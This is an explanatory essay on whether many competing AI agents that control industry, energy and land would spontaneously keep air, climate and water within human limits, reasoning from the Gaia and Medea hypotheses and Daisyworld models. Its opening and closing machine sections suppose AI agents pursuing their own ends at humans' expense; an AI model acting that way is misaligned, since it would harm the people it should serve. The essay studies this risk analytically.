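# Would Many Competing AI Agents Preserve the Conditions Humans Need?

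## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

The Gaia hypothesis is the claim that organisms and their surroundings form a system that keeps Earth fit for life. The British chemist James Lovelock proposed it in 1972 and developed it with the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis. Biologists and Earth scientists have argued about it ever since, and much of the argument is about the general question of how a condition that every organism depends on could stay steady when no organism is trying to keep it steady.

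A version of the puzzle now arises for machines. Companies already run AI systems as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, and some run them in large teams. Suppose such agents became very numerous, controlled much of the world's industry, energy and land, and each pursued its own ends. Would the air, climate, water and soil that people need survive this competition if none of the agents aimed to keep humans alive? In his last book, Lovelock forecast that intelligent machines would need a cool planet much as people do.

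Earth's history is the closest thing we have to a long test of whether competition can preserve habitable conditions. Organisms have competed for more than three billion years without a common plan, and the planet is still habitable. The comparison is imperfect because AI agents, unlike microbes, can foresee consequences. But the dispute over the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life helps keep Earth habitable, has produced explicit models, sharp objections and geological evidence, and nothing comparable exists for populations of AI agents.

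### The Gaia hypothesis

In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, Lovelock and Margulis (1974) started from the growth in the Sun's output, estimated at the time to be at least 30% since life began. Yet they read the geological record as showing that the oceans never froze and the mean temperature never rose above 50 °C. They calculated that under the dimmer early Sun, an atmosphere of nitrogen with about as much carbon dioxide as today's would have left the surface at roughly −5 °C. They also considered oxygen and methane, which react with each other and so should not persist together on a dead planet. Both persist in Earth's air, at concentrations some thirty orders of magnitude away from chemical equilibrium, because organisms keep replacing them.

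Lovelock and Margulis allowed that blind chance might have kept conditions within bounds for so long. As an alternative, they proposed that life took control of its environment early on and has kept it in homeostasis "by and for the biosphere" ever since. The biosphere here means all living organisms together. Homeostasis is physiologists' word for how a body keeps its internal state steady. Lovelock and Margulis compared it to human core temperature, which stays constant while the surroundings range from 0 to 45 °C.

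A heated house has all the parts of such a system. Someone sets the thermostat to 20 °C. When the room cools below that, the thermostat turns the furnace on, and when the room warms above it, the thermostat turns the furnace off. This is negative feedback, a loop in which a change sets off effects that oppose it. The 20 °C is the set point, the value at which the system holds the condition. The result is regulation, which means the room stays near 20 °C even as the weather changes. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, the furnace runs when the room is hot and stops when it is cold, so a warm room gets hotter and a cold one gets colder. This is positive feedback, a loop in which a change sets off effects that enlarge it. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here. A working thermostat can still make the house uncomfortable, because it will hold the room at 50 °C if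 someone turns the dial that high.

A person sets the thermostat in a house, but nobody chose a set point for Earth, and Lovelock (1989) denied that the system needs one chosen for it. Daisyworld, the imaginary planet on which he modelled his idea, has no set point fixed in advance. Its temperature settles where the organisms' growth and their effect on the temperature balance out.

### Weak and strong Gaia

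The early Gaia papers made many claims at once, and critics soon asked which one was to be tested. The most persistent critic has been James Kirchner, an Earth scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Kirchner (1989), in *The Gaia hypothesis*, found that the name covered several distinct hypotheses, ranging from the self-evident to the highly speculative. Serrelli (2013), in *The Gaia narrative and its link with symbiosis and symbiogenesis*, describes the four that Kirchner distinguished. Coevolutionary Gaia is the claim that life and its surroundings influence each other. Homeostatic Gaia holds that life's influence is mainly stabilising, because negative feedback outweighs positive. Geophysiological Gaia likens the biosphere to one immense organism, and optimizing Gaia holds that life alters its surroundings towards conditions that favour it. Kirchner thought the coevolutionary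 claim was true but not new, and that the geophysiological and optimizing claims were too ill-defined to test.

He divided the remaining category, homeostatic Gaia, into a weak and a strong form, both of which Bauman (1988) quotes in *The Feasibility of a Testable Gaia Hypothesis*. In the weak form, "the dominant interactions between the biotic and abiotic worlds", meaning the living and non-living worlds, "are stabilizing". In the strong form, those interactions make Earth's physical environment "significantly more stable than it would have been without life". Weak Gaia could be true even if rocks and oceans alone would have kept the planet almost as stable. Testing strong Gaia requires a comparison with a lifeless Earth, which researchers have to model because nobody can observe one.

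The meanings of "weak" and "strong" vary. According to an account of the 1988 conference on Gaia at Gaian Systems, Kirchner used "weak" for the claim that life alters its environment and "strong" for the claim that Earth is an organism. The definitions Bauman quotes are more useful here because both are about stability.

Gaia's defenders have changed their claims too. By 1989 Lovelock was describing a theory in which organisms and their environment evolve as one tightly coupled process, and self-regulation emerges from the whole. In 1995 he declared the original formulation wrong. Kirchner, in *The Gaia Hypothesis* (2003), reviewed three decades of restatements and concluded that most writers had abandoned the phrase "by and for the biosphere". Two claims remained: that feedbacks involving life help to regulate the environment, and that they help to keep it habitable. Kirchner accepts that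 such feedbacks exist, but he thinks it a serious possibility that in many cases the climate stayed fairly stable in spite of life's feedbacks rather than because of them.

### The Medea hypothesis

Peter Ward, a palaeontologist at the University of Washington, went much further in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children. He claims that life, on balance, shortens the time a planet stays habitable. A Publishers Weekly review, quoted by the bookseller NHBS, put the loss at perhaps a billion years. According to Scientific American's *Paleontologist Peter Ward's "Medea hypothesis"*, Ward used a hotel analogy to explain the disagreement to a New York audience. Gaians expect the guests to repaint their rooms and leave fresh flowers, while Medeans expect them to throw the furniture out of the window.

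In Ward's account, the mechanism is evolution, which repeatedly produces innovations that benefit the organisms that have them but harm most existing life. His examples from the geological record range from the first oxygen-producing microbes to the first forests. In the University of Washington's announcement of the book, he predicted that living and geological processes would keep removing carbon dioxide from the air until it fell from about 380 parts per million, the level at the time, to about 10, too little for any plant. He said oxygen would fall to 1% of the atmosphere within 20 million years of the plants' disappearance.

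The two hypotheses are less symmetrical than their names suggest. Ward's is about life's net effect over a planet's lifetime, so it allows for long periods of good regulation between disasters. Even Ward, the more pessimistic of the two men, thinks Earth could stay habitable for longer if somebody sets out to keep it so. He calls intelligence "the only fix" and wants people to engineer microbes to produce food and energy, and perhaps to manage carbon dioxide.

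### What "spontaneous" leaves out

The question is about protection of people that arises spontaneously, as a by-product of what agents do for their own reasons. This excludes deliberate rescue of Ward's kind, as well as AI systems whose developers trained them to look after humans, laws that cap pollution to protect public health, and machinery that engineers build to keep cities liveable. Any of these might work, perhaps better than anything spontaneous, but their success would be evidence about good design rather than about spontaneous protection.

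Preservation can count as spontaneous even if the agents plan, bargain and adopt rules, as long as the rules are not meant to keep humans alive. For example, the owners of rival computing centres might agree to limit the heat they release into a shared river because warm water cools their machines badly. If the limit also preserved the fish for a town downstream, that benefit would count as spontaneous.

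Biology has many by-products of this sort. Kirchner's example is legumes, which draw nitrogen from the air with the help of nodules on their roots. The nodules keep as much of the nitrogen as possible for the plant, but some leaks out and benefits the surrounding soil. Natural selection favours the trait because it helps the plant, and would favour it equally if the side effect were harmful.

Early Gaia writing was not always so careful. Lovelock and Margulis called the atmosphere a "contrivance" and argued that producing a warming gas was not enough to control the temperature, which required a system able to sense an unfavourable trend and act against it. Such language made it easy to suspect a hidden purpose. Lovelock later offered Daisyworld as a demonstration of "why foresight and planning need not be invoked to explain automatic regulation", and this is the sense of Gaia relevant to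 competing AI agents.

### The human range

"Fit for life" is a much looser standard than "fit for people". Kirchner points out that the conditions in which at least some organisms can live span more than 60 °C in temperature and at least a hundredfold in oxygen. The human range, meaning the levels of temperature, oxygen, water, food and pollution at which people can live, is a small part of that.

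Ordinary air is about 21% oxygen. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration classes air with less than 19.5% oxygen as oxygen-deficient and air with more than 23.5% as oxygen-enriched. Enriched air makes fires more likely. These limits are cautious. People in the highest mountain towns live with little more than half the oxygen pressure at sea level, though newcomers fare badly there.

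The useful measure for heat is wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, because it combines heat with humidity. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued in 2010 that a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, sustained for some hours, would kill even healthy people resting in the shade, because sweat could no longer cool them. The true limit is probably lower. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues reported in 2022 that the core temperatures of healthy young adults in a heated chamber began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid air.

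The limits on water and land are less fixed than the temperature at which sweating stops cooling the body. Under an index devised by the hydrologist Malin Falkenmark, a country is under water stress if it has less than 1,700 cubic metres of renewable fresh water per person per year, and suffers scarcity below 1,000. Most of that water goes into growing food. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, but that figure reflects present practice, and better yields would lower it. Desalination and indoor agriculture could ease both limits further as long as people had the energy to run them, though they might have to bid against competing machines for that energy.

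### Four conditions

For spontaneous protection to work, four things have to be true of each variable that the agents are able to disturb:

1. The variable affects how well the agents do. If a machine runs equally well at any level of oxygen, a fall in oxygen gives it no reason to act, and competition will not favour the machines that happen to restore it.
2. The agents that gain from a departure push the variable back. Kirchner describes a case of each kind. Nitrogen-fixing plants do best in poor soil, and as they spread they enrich it, which erodes their own advantage. Organisms that hoard a resource do best when it is scarce, and their spread makes it scarcer still.
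3. The variable settles within the human range. Feedback can hold a temperature steady at a value that suits the agents and kills people.
4. The correction comes before people suffer serious harm. Lovelock observed that feedback yields homeostasis only when its strength and timing are right. A loop that repairs the climate over a hundred thousand years may save the biosphere, and it would do nothing for anyone now alive.

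A single failure can be enough, because people need all of these variables at once and extra farmland cannot make up for missing oxygen. Some variables may need no help, either because the agents never disturb them or because chemistry holds them steady whatever the agents do. So a good record alone is weak evidence. If the air has stayed breathable, one still has to show that the response of the organisms or machines kept it that way.

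The third condition is the easiest to overlook, and the early Earth in Lovelock and Margulis's own paper does not meet it. They pictured a planet with surface temperatures close to today's despite a much dimmer Sun, because living things somehow kept up a supply of ammonia that trapped enough heat to keep the oceans liquid. Later researchers have mostly preferred other greenhouse gases, since sunlight destroys ammonia quickly, but they agree that the air contained almost no free oxygen. By the standards of 1974, this early Earth was the most impressive example of Gaia. The microbes of the time prospered there, and oxygen would have poisoned many of them. A human would have had mild weather and open water but would have lost consciousness within a minute from lack of oxygen.

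In *Gaia Is A Tough Bitch*, a chapter from 1995, Margulis described Gaia as "not human-centered" and did not see this as an objection to the hypothesis. She had little patience with readers who hoped for a protective goddess. She expected the Earth system to repair the damage that industry does to it, but probably "in a world devoid of people".

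## How can competitors regulate an environment that none of them aims to regulate?

Lovelock invented Daisyworld, a model in which two kinds of flower compete for ground and their competition keeps the temperature nearly constant. He did so to answer critics such as the biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins, according to the review *Daisyworld* by Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008). Watson and Lovelock (1983) published the equations in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* and warned that they were "not trying to model the Earth". Most of the later argument has been about how special the circumstances have to be for such regulation to appear.

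### The planet and its equations

Daisyworld is a cloudless grey planet with almost no greenhouse effect. It orbits a star that slowly brightens, as the Sun does. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight that reaches them, bare ground reflects 50%, and white daisies reflect 75%. The reflected share is called the albedo. Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5 °C and cannot grow below 5 °C or above 40 °C. Their growth rate, β, follows a curve with a single peak:

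β(T) = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

The temperature in this formula is that of the daisy's own patch, which can differ from the planet's average.

Daisies can spread only onto bare ground. If *w* and *b* are the shares of the planet that white and black daisies cover, the bare share is x = 1 − w − b, and the two populations change at these rates:

dw/dt = w × (x × β(Tw) − 0.3)

db/dt = b × (x × β(Tb) − 0.3)

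Here Tw and Tb are the temperatures of white and black patches, and 0.3 is the death rate. A population expands when its growth rate multiplied by the bare share, *x*, exceeds 0.3, and shrinks when the product is smaller. The two colours compete only through *x*, because neither can seed ground that the other occupies.

The planet's average temperature, T, comes from an energy balance. Its average albedo is A = 0.5x + 0.25b + 0.75w, and it must radiate as much energy as it absorbs:

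σ × (T + 273)⁴ = 917 × L × (1 − A)

σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The star supplies 917 watts per square metre at its standard brightness, and L is its brightness relative to that standard. This is well above what Earth receives on average, because Daisyworld reflects more sunlight than Earth and has almost no greenhouse gases, so it needs more sunlight to stay warm.

Finally, each daisy changes the temperature of its own patch:

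Tb = T + 20 × (A − 0.25)

Tw = T + 20 × (A − 0.75)

A patch darker than the planet's average is warmer than average, and a paler one is cooler. The number 20 measures how well patches are insulated from one another. At that value, a black patch is always 10 °C warmer than a white one, and bare ground is halfway between them.

### A star 20% brighter

On a lifeless Daisyworld the albedo is 0.5 everywhere, and the energy balance gives a temperature of 26.9 °C at standard brightness. If the star brightens by 20%, the temperature rises to 40.9 °C, too hot for any daisy that does not cool its own patch.

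When both kinds of daisy are present and neither population is changing, the bare share *x* times the growth rate β must equal 0.3 for each colour. Both colours face the same *x*, so they must have the same growth rate. Their patches differ by 10 °C, and two different temperatures give the same growth rate only if they are equally far above and below the peak. Black patches must therefore be at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C. The growth rate at both temperatures is 0.918, so the bare share is 0.3 / 0.918, or about 33%.

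The star's brightness affects only how much of the daisies' 67% of the planet each colour covers, and the energy balance determines those shares.

| | Standard brightness | 20% brighter |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeless planet | 26.9 °C | 40.9 °C |
| Planet with daisies | 21.8 °C | 20.1 °C |
| White daisies | 40% of the surface | 58% |
| Black daisies | 27% | 10% |
| Bare ground | 33% | 33% |

The lifeless planet warms by 14 °C, while the planet with daisies cools by almost 2 °C. Watson and Lovelock proved that the planet with daisies must cool as the star brightens, for as long as both colours survive. The planet's temperature is an average over its patches. Black patches settle at 27.5 °C, bare ground at 22.5 °C and white patches at 17.5 °C, however bright the star is. A brighter star briefly warms all of them, which slows the growth of black daisies and speeds up the growth of white ones. White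 daisies replace black ones until every kind of patch is back at its old temperature. By then white patches cover more of the planet, so the average is lower.

Each daisy grows or fails to grow depending on the warmth of its own patch, not on the temperature of the planet as a whole.

### Two reins

Engineers and physiologists call this arrangement rein control. Two opposed groups regulate a condition, each pushing it in only one direction, like the reins on a horse. The scientist Manfred Clynes introduced the idea in 1969 to explain how bodies keep their internal conditions steady. Blood sugar is a standard example, since the hormone insulin lowers it and another hormone, glucagon, raises it. One rein can be enough if the disturbance always comes from the same side. A heater alone can keep a room at 22.5 °C as long as it is colder outside, but a room that also faces hot summers needs a cooler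 as well. Daisyworld has both, since its black daisies warm the planet and its white ones cool it.

In Daisyworld, the two kinds of daisy have to respond differently to the same change in temperature. If warming slowed both equally, their proportions would not shift and nothing would correct the temperature. Black and white daisies share one growth curve, but they respond differently because their temperatures are on opposite sides of its peak. A black patch at 27.5 °C is already too warm, so further warming slows its growth, while the same warming helps a white patch at 17.5 °C, which is too cool.

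Competition makes the control tighter. *The Daisyworld Control System* (Dyke, 2009) reduced the model to one variable and two opposed reins, each pulling the variable in one direction. When each rein had its own resource, the variable still drifted somewhat as the outside disturbance grew. When the reins shared one limited resource, so that more of one meant less of the other, the variable stayed fixed at the value where their two response curves crossed. On Daisyworld, the limited resource is bare ground, which the daisies compete for.

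This regulation works only because of a coincidence: what helps a daisy spread also helps regulate the planet's temperature. On a hot planet, a white daisy spreads because it cools its own patch. The sunlight it reflects would also have warmed the planet, but the daisy gets no extra benefit from preventing that. Wood and colleagues, several of whom built Daisyworld models themselves, call the coincidence a special case and "not particularly prevalent in the real world".

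### Where the regulation gives out

Lenton and Lovelock (2001), in *Daisyworld revisited*, used a slightly stronger star to measure how much the daisies' effect on temperature widens the range of brightness they can survive. A "neutral" daisy, which is the same colour as the ground and so has no effect on temperature, survived while the star's brightness was between 0.74 and 1.11 times the standard. Black and white daisies together survived from 0.68 to 1.50, a range more than twice as wide.

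Regulation ends abruptly when the star's brightness reaches 1.50. The last white daisies overheat and die, the planet darkens, and the temperature jumps. Dimming the star a little does not undo this, because white daisies cannot grow back on the hot, bare planet until the brightness falls to about 1.16.

Lenton and Lovelock also killed half of the daisies at each level of brightness and timed the recovery. Over most of the range, the temperature largely recovered within two generations. Just below a brightness of 1.35, recovery took eleven generations, and at about 1.35 the same cull destroyed all life. Without the cull, the planet at that brightness was still within a few degrees of the daisies' optimum, so a steady temperature was a poor guide to how much more damage the system could take.

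### Reversing the sign

Dyke sets out four ways in which a variable and a population can affect each other. The population may grow or shrink when the variable rises, and it may push the variable up or down. Two combinations give negative feedback. If the variable is temperature, the organisms in these cases either thrive on warmth and cool their surroundings, or suffer from warmth and heat their surroundings. The other two combinations give positive feedback, which amplifies changes in the variable, like the thermostat wired backwards.

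Daisyworld can easily be changed so that the daisies destabilise its temperature. In one such version, black patches are still 5 °C warmer than the planet's average and white patches 5 °C cooler, but black daisies cool the planet as strongly as white ones used to, and white daisies warm it. At standard brightness the two colours can still balance, with the planet at 22.5 °C, but the balance is unstable. A slight chill favours the black daisies, because their patches are warmer, and as they spread they cool the planet further. The white daisies die out and the planet ends up at about 6 °C. A slight warming favours the white daisies, which take over and heat the planet to about 40 °C.

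The runaway stops because daisies grow more slowly both above and below their optimum temperature. At 6 °C even the black patches are at only 11 °C, so additional black daisies would cool the planet to the point where black daisies grow too slowly to replace their dead. Watson and Lovelock found the same limit in a milder reversal, in which white clouds formed over the black daisies so that both colours cooled the planet. The white daisies became extinct, and the black ones held the temperature steady on the cold side of their optimum. Watson and Lovelock concluded that "the worst that can happen" is the loss of the less well-adapted species.

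This limit protects only the surviving daisies. Kirchner makes the general point that runaway feedback can push conditions beyond what other organisms can bear, though not beyond what the organisms causing it can bear. A third species that needed about 20 °C would have died in both outcomes of the full reversal. The limit also depends on the growth curve turning down again. Watson and Lovelock say that every living thing has an optimum temperature, but a population that did better the further a variable moved in one direction would lack even this limit.

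### Cheats

Dawkins raised a different problem. Making pigment must use some of a daisy's resources. A daisy that made none could put those resources into growth and still benefit from the climate that the others maintain. It seems that such daisies should spread until no pigmented ones are left to regulate the climate.

Lovelock tested this by adding grey daisies, the same colour as the ground, that grew 5% faster than the others. Lenton and Lovelock repeated the test and found that the grey daisies did little harm. Life persisted over exactly the same range of brightness as before, and the total amount of life rose slightly, though the planet took a little longer to recover from a cull. Grey daisies dominated while the temperature was comfortable and declined when it was not.

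In the worked example, suppose that grey daisies are the only daisies on the planet at standard brightness. They do not alter the temperature, which is 26.9 °C, and they grow at a rate of 0.98 even with their 5% bonus. A white daisy that arrives there cools its patch to 21.9 °C and grows at a rate of almost exactly 1. It spreads despite the growth it gives up to make pigment, because the cooling adds more to its growth rate than the bonus adds to that of the grey daisies. With both kinds present, the planet settles at 26.4 °C. When the star becomes 20% brighter, white daisies expand to nearly 40% of the surface and the planet settles at 24.5 °C.

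Cheats leave the planet 4 or 5 °C warmer than black and white daisies alone would, because with cheats present, white pigment gives no net advantage until conditions are worse. The effect grows with the burden of making pigment. If cheats grew 50% faster, white daisies would gain a foothold only when bare ground had reached about 34 °C, and under the brighter star the planet would settle at about 33 °C instead of 20 °C. The daisies would still regulate the temperature, but they would hold the planet far from the temperature where they grow best. How far a variable drifts before anyone corrects it depends on how much the correction disadvantages the individual that makes it.

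Lenton and Lovelock acknowledge that regulation can emerge only from traits that give their carriers a net benefit. Their result is therefore not evidence that cheats are harmless when those who correct the environment gain no individual benefit from doing so.

### Daisies that get used to it

A daisy whose patch is too hot can change the patch's temperature, or its descendants can evolve to grow best in the heat. The original model allows only the first. On a planet with both black and white daisies, every black daisy lives at 27.5 °C although it would grow best at 22.5 °C, so a mutant black daisy that grew best at 27.5 °C would outgrow its relatives.

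Robertson and Robinson (1998), in *Darwinian Daisyworld*, let the daisies' preferred temperature shift towards the prevailing temperature, and the planet lost its ability to regulate itself. As the star brightened, black daisies adapted to the warmth instead of declining, so white daisies could not spread and cool the planet. Weber and Robinson (2004), in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, also conclude that daisies no longer regulate the temperature when they can adapt to it.

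A single well-adapted newcomer can destroy this regulation. Wood and colleagues describe a 1991 variant of Daisyworld in which Ralph Keeling introduced a plant he called kudzu, after the invasive vine. It was as dark as a black daisy but grew best at 33 °C. At temperatures where black daisies would normally dominate, kudzu drove them out and kept warming the planet. The white daisies died next. Kudzu alone could do little to regulate the temperature, and eventually all life died.

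Lenton and Lovelock replied that Robertson and Robinson had made adaptation too easy. Their daisies could adapt to any temperature, even one near absolute zero, with no loss of growth. Real organisms are made of molecules that freeze, fall apart or react too slowly outside certain limits. When Lenton and Lovelock made growth decline towards such limits, life lasted over a range of brightness from 0.51 to 2.32, much wider than in the original model, and they concluded that regulation had returned.

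They also measured how much small changes in the star's brightness moved the temperature with and without life, and the results are less encouraging than that conclusion. In the original Daisyworld, the lifeless planet's temperature swings were on average about five times as large as the living planet's. With adapting daisies, they were only about 1.4 times as large. Life lasted longer mainly because the daisies tolerated more temperature change, not because they made the planet much steadier. The daisies survive either way, but a species that cannot adapt as fast depends on a steady temperature.

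Later work suggests that regulation depends on how fast colour evolves relative to preferred temperature. Hywel Williams and Jason Noble let both traits mutate. When colour changed much more slowly than preference, regulation failed. When colour changed fast enough, regulation returned, and when it changed faster still, the planet's temperature stayed steady for a time, became unstable, and then settled at a higher level. In a 2006 model by Andrew Wood and others, both traits evolved on a map of the whole planet, and regulation was lost and restored in cycles lasting hundreds of generations. Dark daisies that had evolved to prefer heat spread through the crowded population and worsened conditions for all the daisies, until numbers collapsed. Areas that happened to be free of these mutants recovered first, and regulation returned until similar mutants appeared.

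### Was the result built in?

Watson and Lovelock chose two species with exactly the colours needed to regulate the planet's temperature. Evolutionary biologists asked how such a pair could have arisen, since planets do not reproduce and so natural selection cannot favour those whose flowers regulate temperature well.

Lenton and Lovelock started their model with a single grey daisy that had no effect on temperature. Its offspring could become darker or paler through small random mutations. A darker form spread first, while the planet was cold. As the star brightened, one paler form after another took over, and the temperature stayed a little above the daisies' optimum until even the palest form the model allowed could not keep the planet cool enough. When Lenton and Lovelock let daisies evolve into perfect mirrors, regulation lasted until the star reached 3.2 times its standard brightness,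 enough to heat a lifeless planet to 130 °C.

Nobody has to pick the species in advance, but the right mutants have to appear in time. When mutation was ten times less likely, only one of ten runs produced the full series of paler daisies. In two others, no new form ever became common, and life ended when the original grey daisy overheated.

This answers the objection about the choice of species, but all of these runs rest on a deeper assumption, that a daisy that cools itself also cools the planet. Lenton and Lovelock acknowledge that they considered only this class of feedback. In nature the two effects need not coincide, because selection favours traits that help their carriers whatever the side effects, as with the legumes that leak nitrogen. Kirchner adds that, to the extent that a trait improves shared surroundings, it gives its carrier no advantage over its neighbours.

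Changing the number 20 in the patch formulas to 0 gives Kirchner's case, in which winds spread heat perfectly. Every patch is then at the planet's average temperature, so black and white daisies grow equally fast in any climate. Their proportions never respond to the climate, and the regulation by two colours disappears. According to Wood and colleagues, it also fails when no heat passes between patches. Weber and Robinson found the treatment of heat transport essential to the result. Regulation in Daisyworld requires each daisy's effect on temperature to be partly local, so that daisies making a correction benefit more than their rivals, and partly shared, so that the correction reaches the rest of the planet.

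Daisyworld therefore shows that regulation does not require foresight, agreement or altruism. It cannot show how often what benefits individual organisms also helps regulate their environment. Dyke himself raises the objection that the model includes only helpful feedbacks, and he and others have since built models that assign organisms' effects on the environment at random.

### From daisies to machines

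The equations could describe any population, living or not, that grows or shrinks with local conditions and alters those conditions as it does so. Daisyworld tests the first two of the four conditions for spontaneous protection.

The first condition is that the variable affects how well the agents do. Robertson and Robinson's daisies met this condition at first, then evolved until they no longer did. Machines might do so faster, because a designer can specify a component that tolerates heat without waiting for a mutation. If a computing company finds it cheaper to buy chips that run hot than to cool the air around them, competition will favour those chips, and the company will lose its reason to keep the air cool. Lenton and Lovelock based their limits on adaptation on the chemistry of living cells, so we can't assume they apply to machines.

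The second condition is that the agents' response opposes the change. In a hot summer, the owner of a computing centre might install a white roof or an air conditioner. A white roof reflects sunlight, which cools the building and, very slightly, the neighbourhood. An air conditioner cools the building by pumping its heat into the street, and adds heat from its own motor. Both make the owner better off, so competition will spread both. The roof works like a white daisy in the original model, but the air conditioner amplifies the warming, because the machines run more as the street gets hotter, which heats the street further. The owners' motives are the same in both cases, so knowing them isn't enough to predict whether the temperature will rise or fall.

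Some of the variables that matter most to people can't be changed for one competitor alone. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a machine that removed it would cool its competitors as much as itself while using only its own resources. This is equivalent to Daisyworld with the 20 changed to 0. Competition among machines would not favour the removal unless the machine gained something else from it, such as carbon to build with. It would then keep removing carbon dioxide for as long as the carbon was worth having, whatever the temperature.

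## If regulation emerges, whose needs does it serve?

Daisyworld keeps its temperature steady because a daisy that cools its own patch also cools the planet. In *Environmental regulation can arise under minimal assumptions*, McDonald-Gibson, Dyke and colleagues (2008) removed that link by dropping the requirement that traits which help regulate a shared variable must benefit their carriers. Regulation still appeared, so it may arise more easily than Kirchner's objection to Daisyworld suggests. But when the organisms' effects aren't tied to their interests, the variable need not settle at a level that suits them, let alone anyone else.

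### Preferences and effects drawn at random

In *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems*, Dyke and Weaver (2013) made the idea as general as they could. Their model contains many "biotic components". A component can be a species, a population or any other group whose members all respond to the environment in the same way and have the same effect on it. Components affect one another only through the environment, so they don't compete for ground or eat one another. The environment has one or more variables, and life is possible where each variable lies between 0 and 100.

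The computer gives each component two fixed traits, chosen at random. The first, μ, is the value of the variable at which the component does best, from 0 to 100. The second, ω, is the component's effect on the variable, from −1 (pushes it down hard) to +1 (pushes it up hard). The traits are independent, so if the variable is temperature, a component that does best in the cold is as likely to warm the world as to cool it.

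With a single variable, E, the abundance of a component is:

a = exp(−(E − μ)² / (2 × 5²))

This is 1 at the component's preferred value, 0.61 at a distance of 5 and 0.14 at a distance of 10. The variable itself changes at the rate:

τ × dE/dt = P + F

F is the combined push of all the components on E, calculated by multiplying each component's effect by its abundance and adding the results. P is pressure from outside, like the brightening star in Daisyworld, and τ sets how slowly E responds. E rests wherever P and F cancel. The resting point is stable if F falls as E rises, because any drift then meets a push in the opposite direction.

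In a simple case with two components, one does best when the variable is at 45 and the other when it is at 55. The variable settles between these values only if the first component pushes it up and the second pushes it down. This is rein control again, but chance sets the direction of each push. Up and down are equally likely, so this arrangement occurs one time in four. If both effects have full strength, the variable rests at 50, where each component has 61% of its greatest abundance. If it drifts up to 52, the first component shrinks to 38% and the second grows to 84%, so the downward push becomes stronger than the upward one and brings the variable back.

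Each component here pushes the variable away from the value that suits it best, and conditions stay tolerable for it only because the other pushes back. Dyke and Weaver report that such arrangements arise often in their model, where selection acts only on how well a component suits the environment, not on how it changes the environment.

### Holding, then jumping

Small outside pressures hardly move the two-component system. A steady upward pressure of 0.3 shifts the resting point from 50 to 51.3, and a pressure of 0.6 shifts it to 52.7. At about 0.89, the components' resistance reaches its maximum. Any more pressure drives the variable past the point of greatest resistance. Beyond that point, resistance weakens as the variable rises, so negative feedback becomes positive feedback.

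In a larger population, other components may stop the variable at a higher value. Dyke and Weaver ran the model with 100 components and one variable, which started at 10, and raised the pressure steadily from zero. Without the components' influence, the variable would have risen faster and faster. Instead, it stayed almost fixed while the components' combined push grew to match the pressure. The variable then jumped to a higher value, held there, and jumped again. Each of these levels is a stable state, to which the system returns after a small disturbance.

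Easing the pressure that caused a jump does not simply undo it. In one example, the system could return to its old state only after the pressure dropped a long way and the system passed through a third state. With two variables, Weaver and Dyke's *Tipping points in Complex Coupled Life-Environment Systems* reports several jumps that no reversal of the original pressure could undo.

They also calculated that the average number of stable states falls in proportion to exp(−P²/2), where P is the pressure measured in units of the components' typical combined push. With one variable and the settings above, the average is about 2.3 stable states without pressure, 0.3 when the pressure is twice the typical push and 0.03 when it is three times. Random components can therefore hold a variable steady against moderate pressure, but under strong pressure there is usually no stable state left.

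Someone watching such a system would get some warning of a jump. In Weaver and Dyke (2015), *Early warning signals in complex ecosystems*, the variable recovered from small disturbances more and more slowly as a jump approached. The slowing did not show how large the jump would be or whether it could be reversed. This later version of the model added competition between components and feedback from the non-living environment, and several stable states still appeared unless the non-living feedback was strongly destabilising. Discussing today's climate and ecosystems, Weaver and Dyke warn that a new state may suit humans less than the old one.

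### Adding more variables

People need several conditions at once, so the model's behaviour with multiple variables matters more here than the single-variable run. Dyke and Weaver report two results with opposing implications.

The first is that stable states multiply. For a very large population, the expected number is:

n = (R / (2√2 × π × σ))ᴺ

R is the width of the range in which life is possible (100), σ is the width of each component's tolerance (5) and N is the number of variables. The fraction in brackets is about 2.25, so the formula gives roughly 2 stable states for one variable, 5 for two, 11 for three and 26 for four. A stable state is rarer at any given point when there are more variables, because all of them must be at rest at once, but each new variable adds enough combinations that the total still grows exponentially.

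The second result is that adding variables makes the system less likely to stay within the range on its way to a stable state. Dyke and Weaver started the model at random points within the range. With one variable, it stayed in range about 80% of the time. That figure fell roughly in a straight line as they added variables, to about 20% with four. Four unconnected variables, each with an 80% chance, would all have stayed in range 41% of the time, so the connections between them lower the chance further. Every component affects every variable, and the system often takes an indirect route on which one variable leaves the range while another is settling.

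Having many stable states is therefore little reassurance that a system will preserve the conditions humans need. Dyke and Weaver let a four-variable system with a million components settle, then gave it a sudden shock. It became steady again, which would count as success if only steadiness mattered, but at a different combination of values.

### An illustration: landing in the human range

The range from 0 to 100 stands for conditions that some component can live in. Humans can live in only a small part of the corresponding range on Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that stable states are spread evenly over a range five times as wide as the human one, and that a system settles into one of them at random. A single variable would then suit people one time in five. If people need three independent variables to be right, the chance is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or one in 125.

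Dyke and Weaver measured how often the system stayed within bounds that suit life of some kind, and that figure fell in a roughly straight line from 80% to 20%. The illustration instead gives the chance that a system that has already settled did so in one small part of those bounds, and this chance shrinks by a factor of five with each variable. The illustration spreads the stable states evenly, which fits their model because the random draws favour no part of the range. But it also treats the variables as independent, which doesn't fit, because the model's components affect all the variables together. The one in 125 shows how fast the odds fall when nothing steers the outcome, but it is not an estimate of anyone's chances on Earth.

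The illustration also leaves out an advantage people have, which is that Earth is already in the human range. If a stable state keeps temperature or oxygen near its current level, the effects of a modest disturbance will fade. Even after a jump, the new values aren't necessarily random across the whole range. In the two-variable runs that Weaver and Dyke examined, many jumps barely changed one of the variables.

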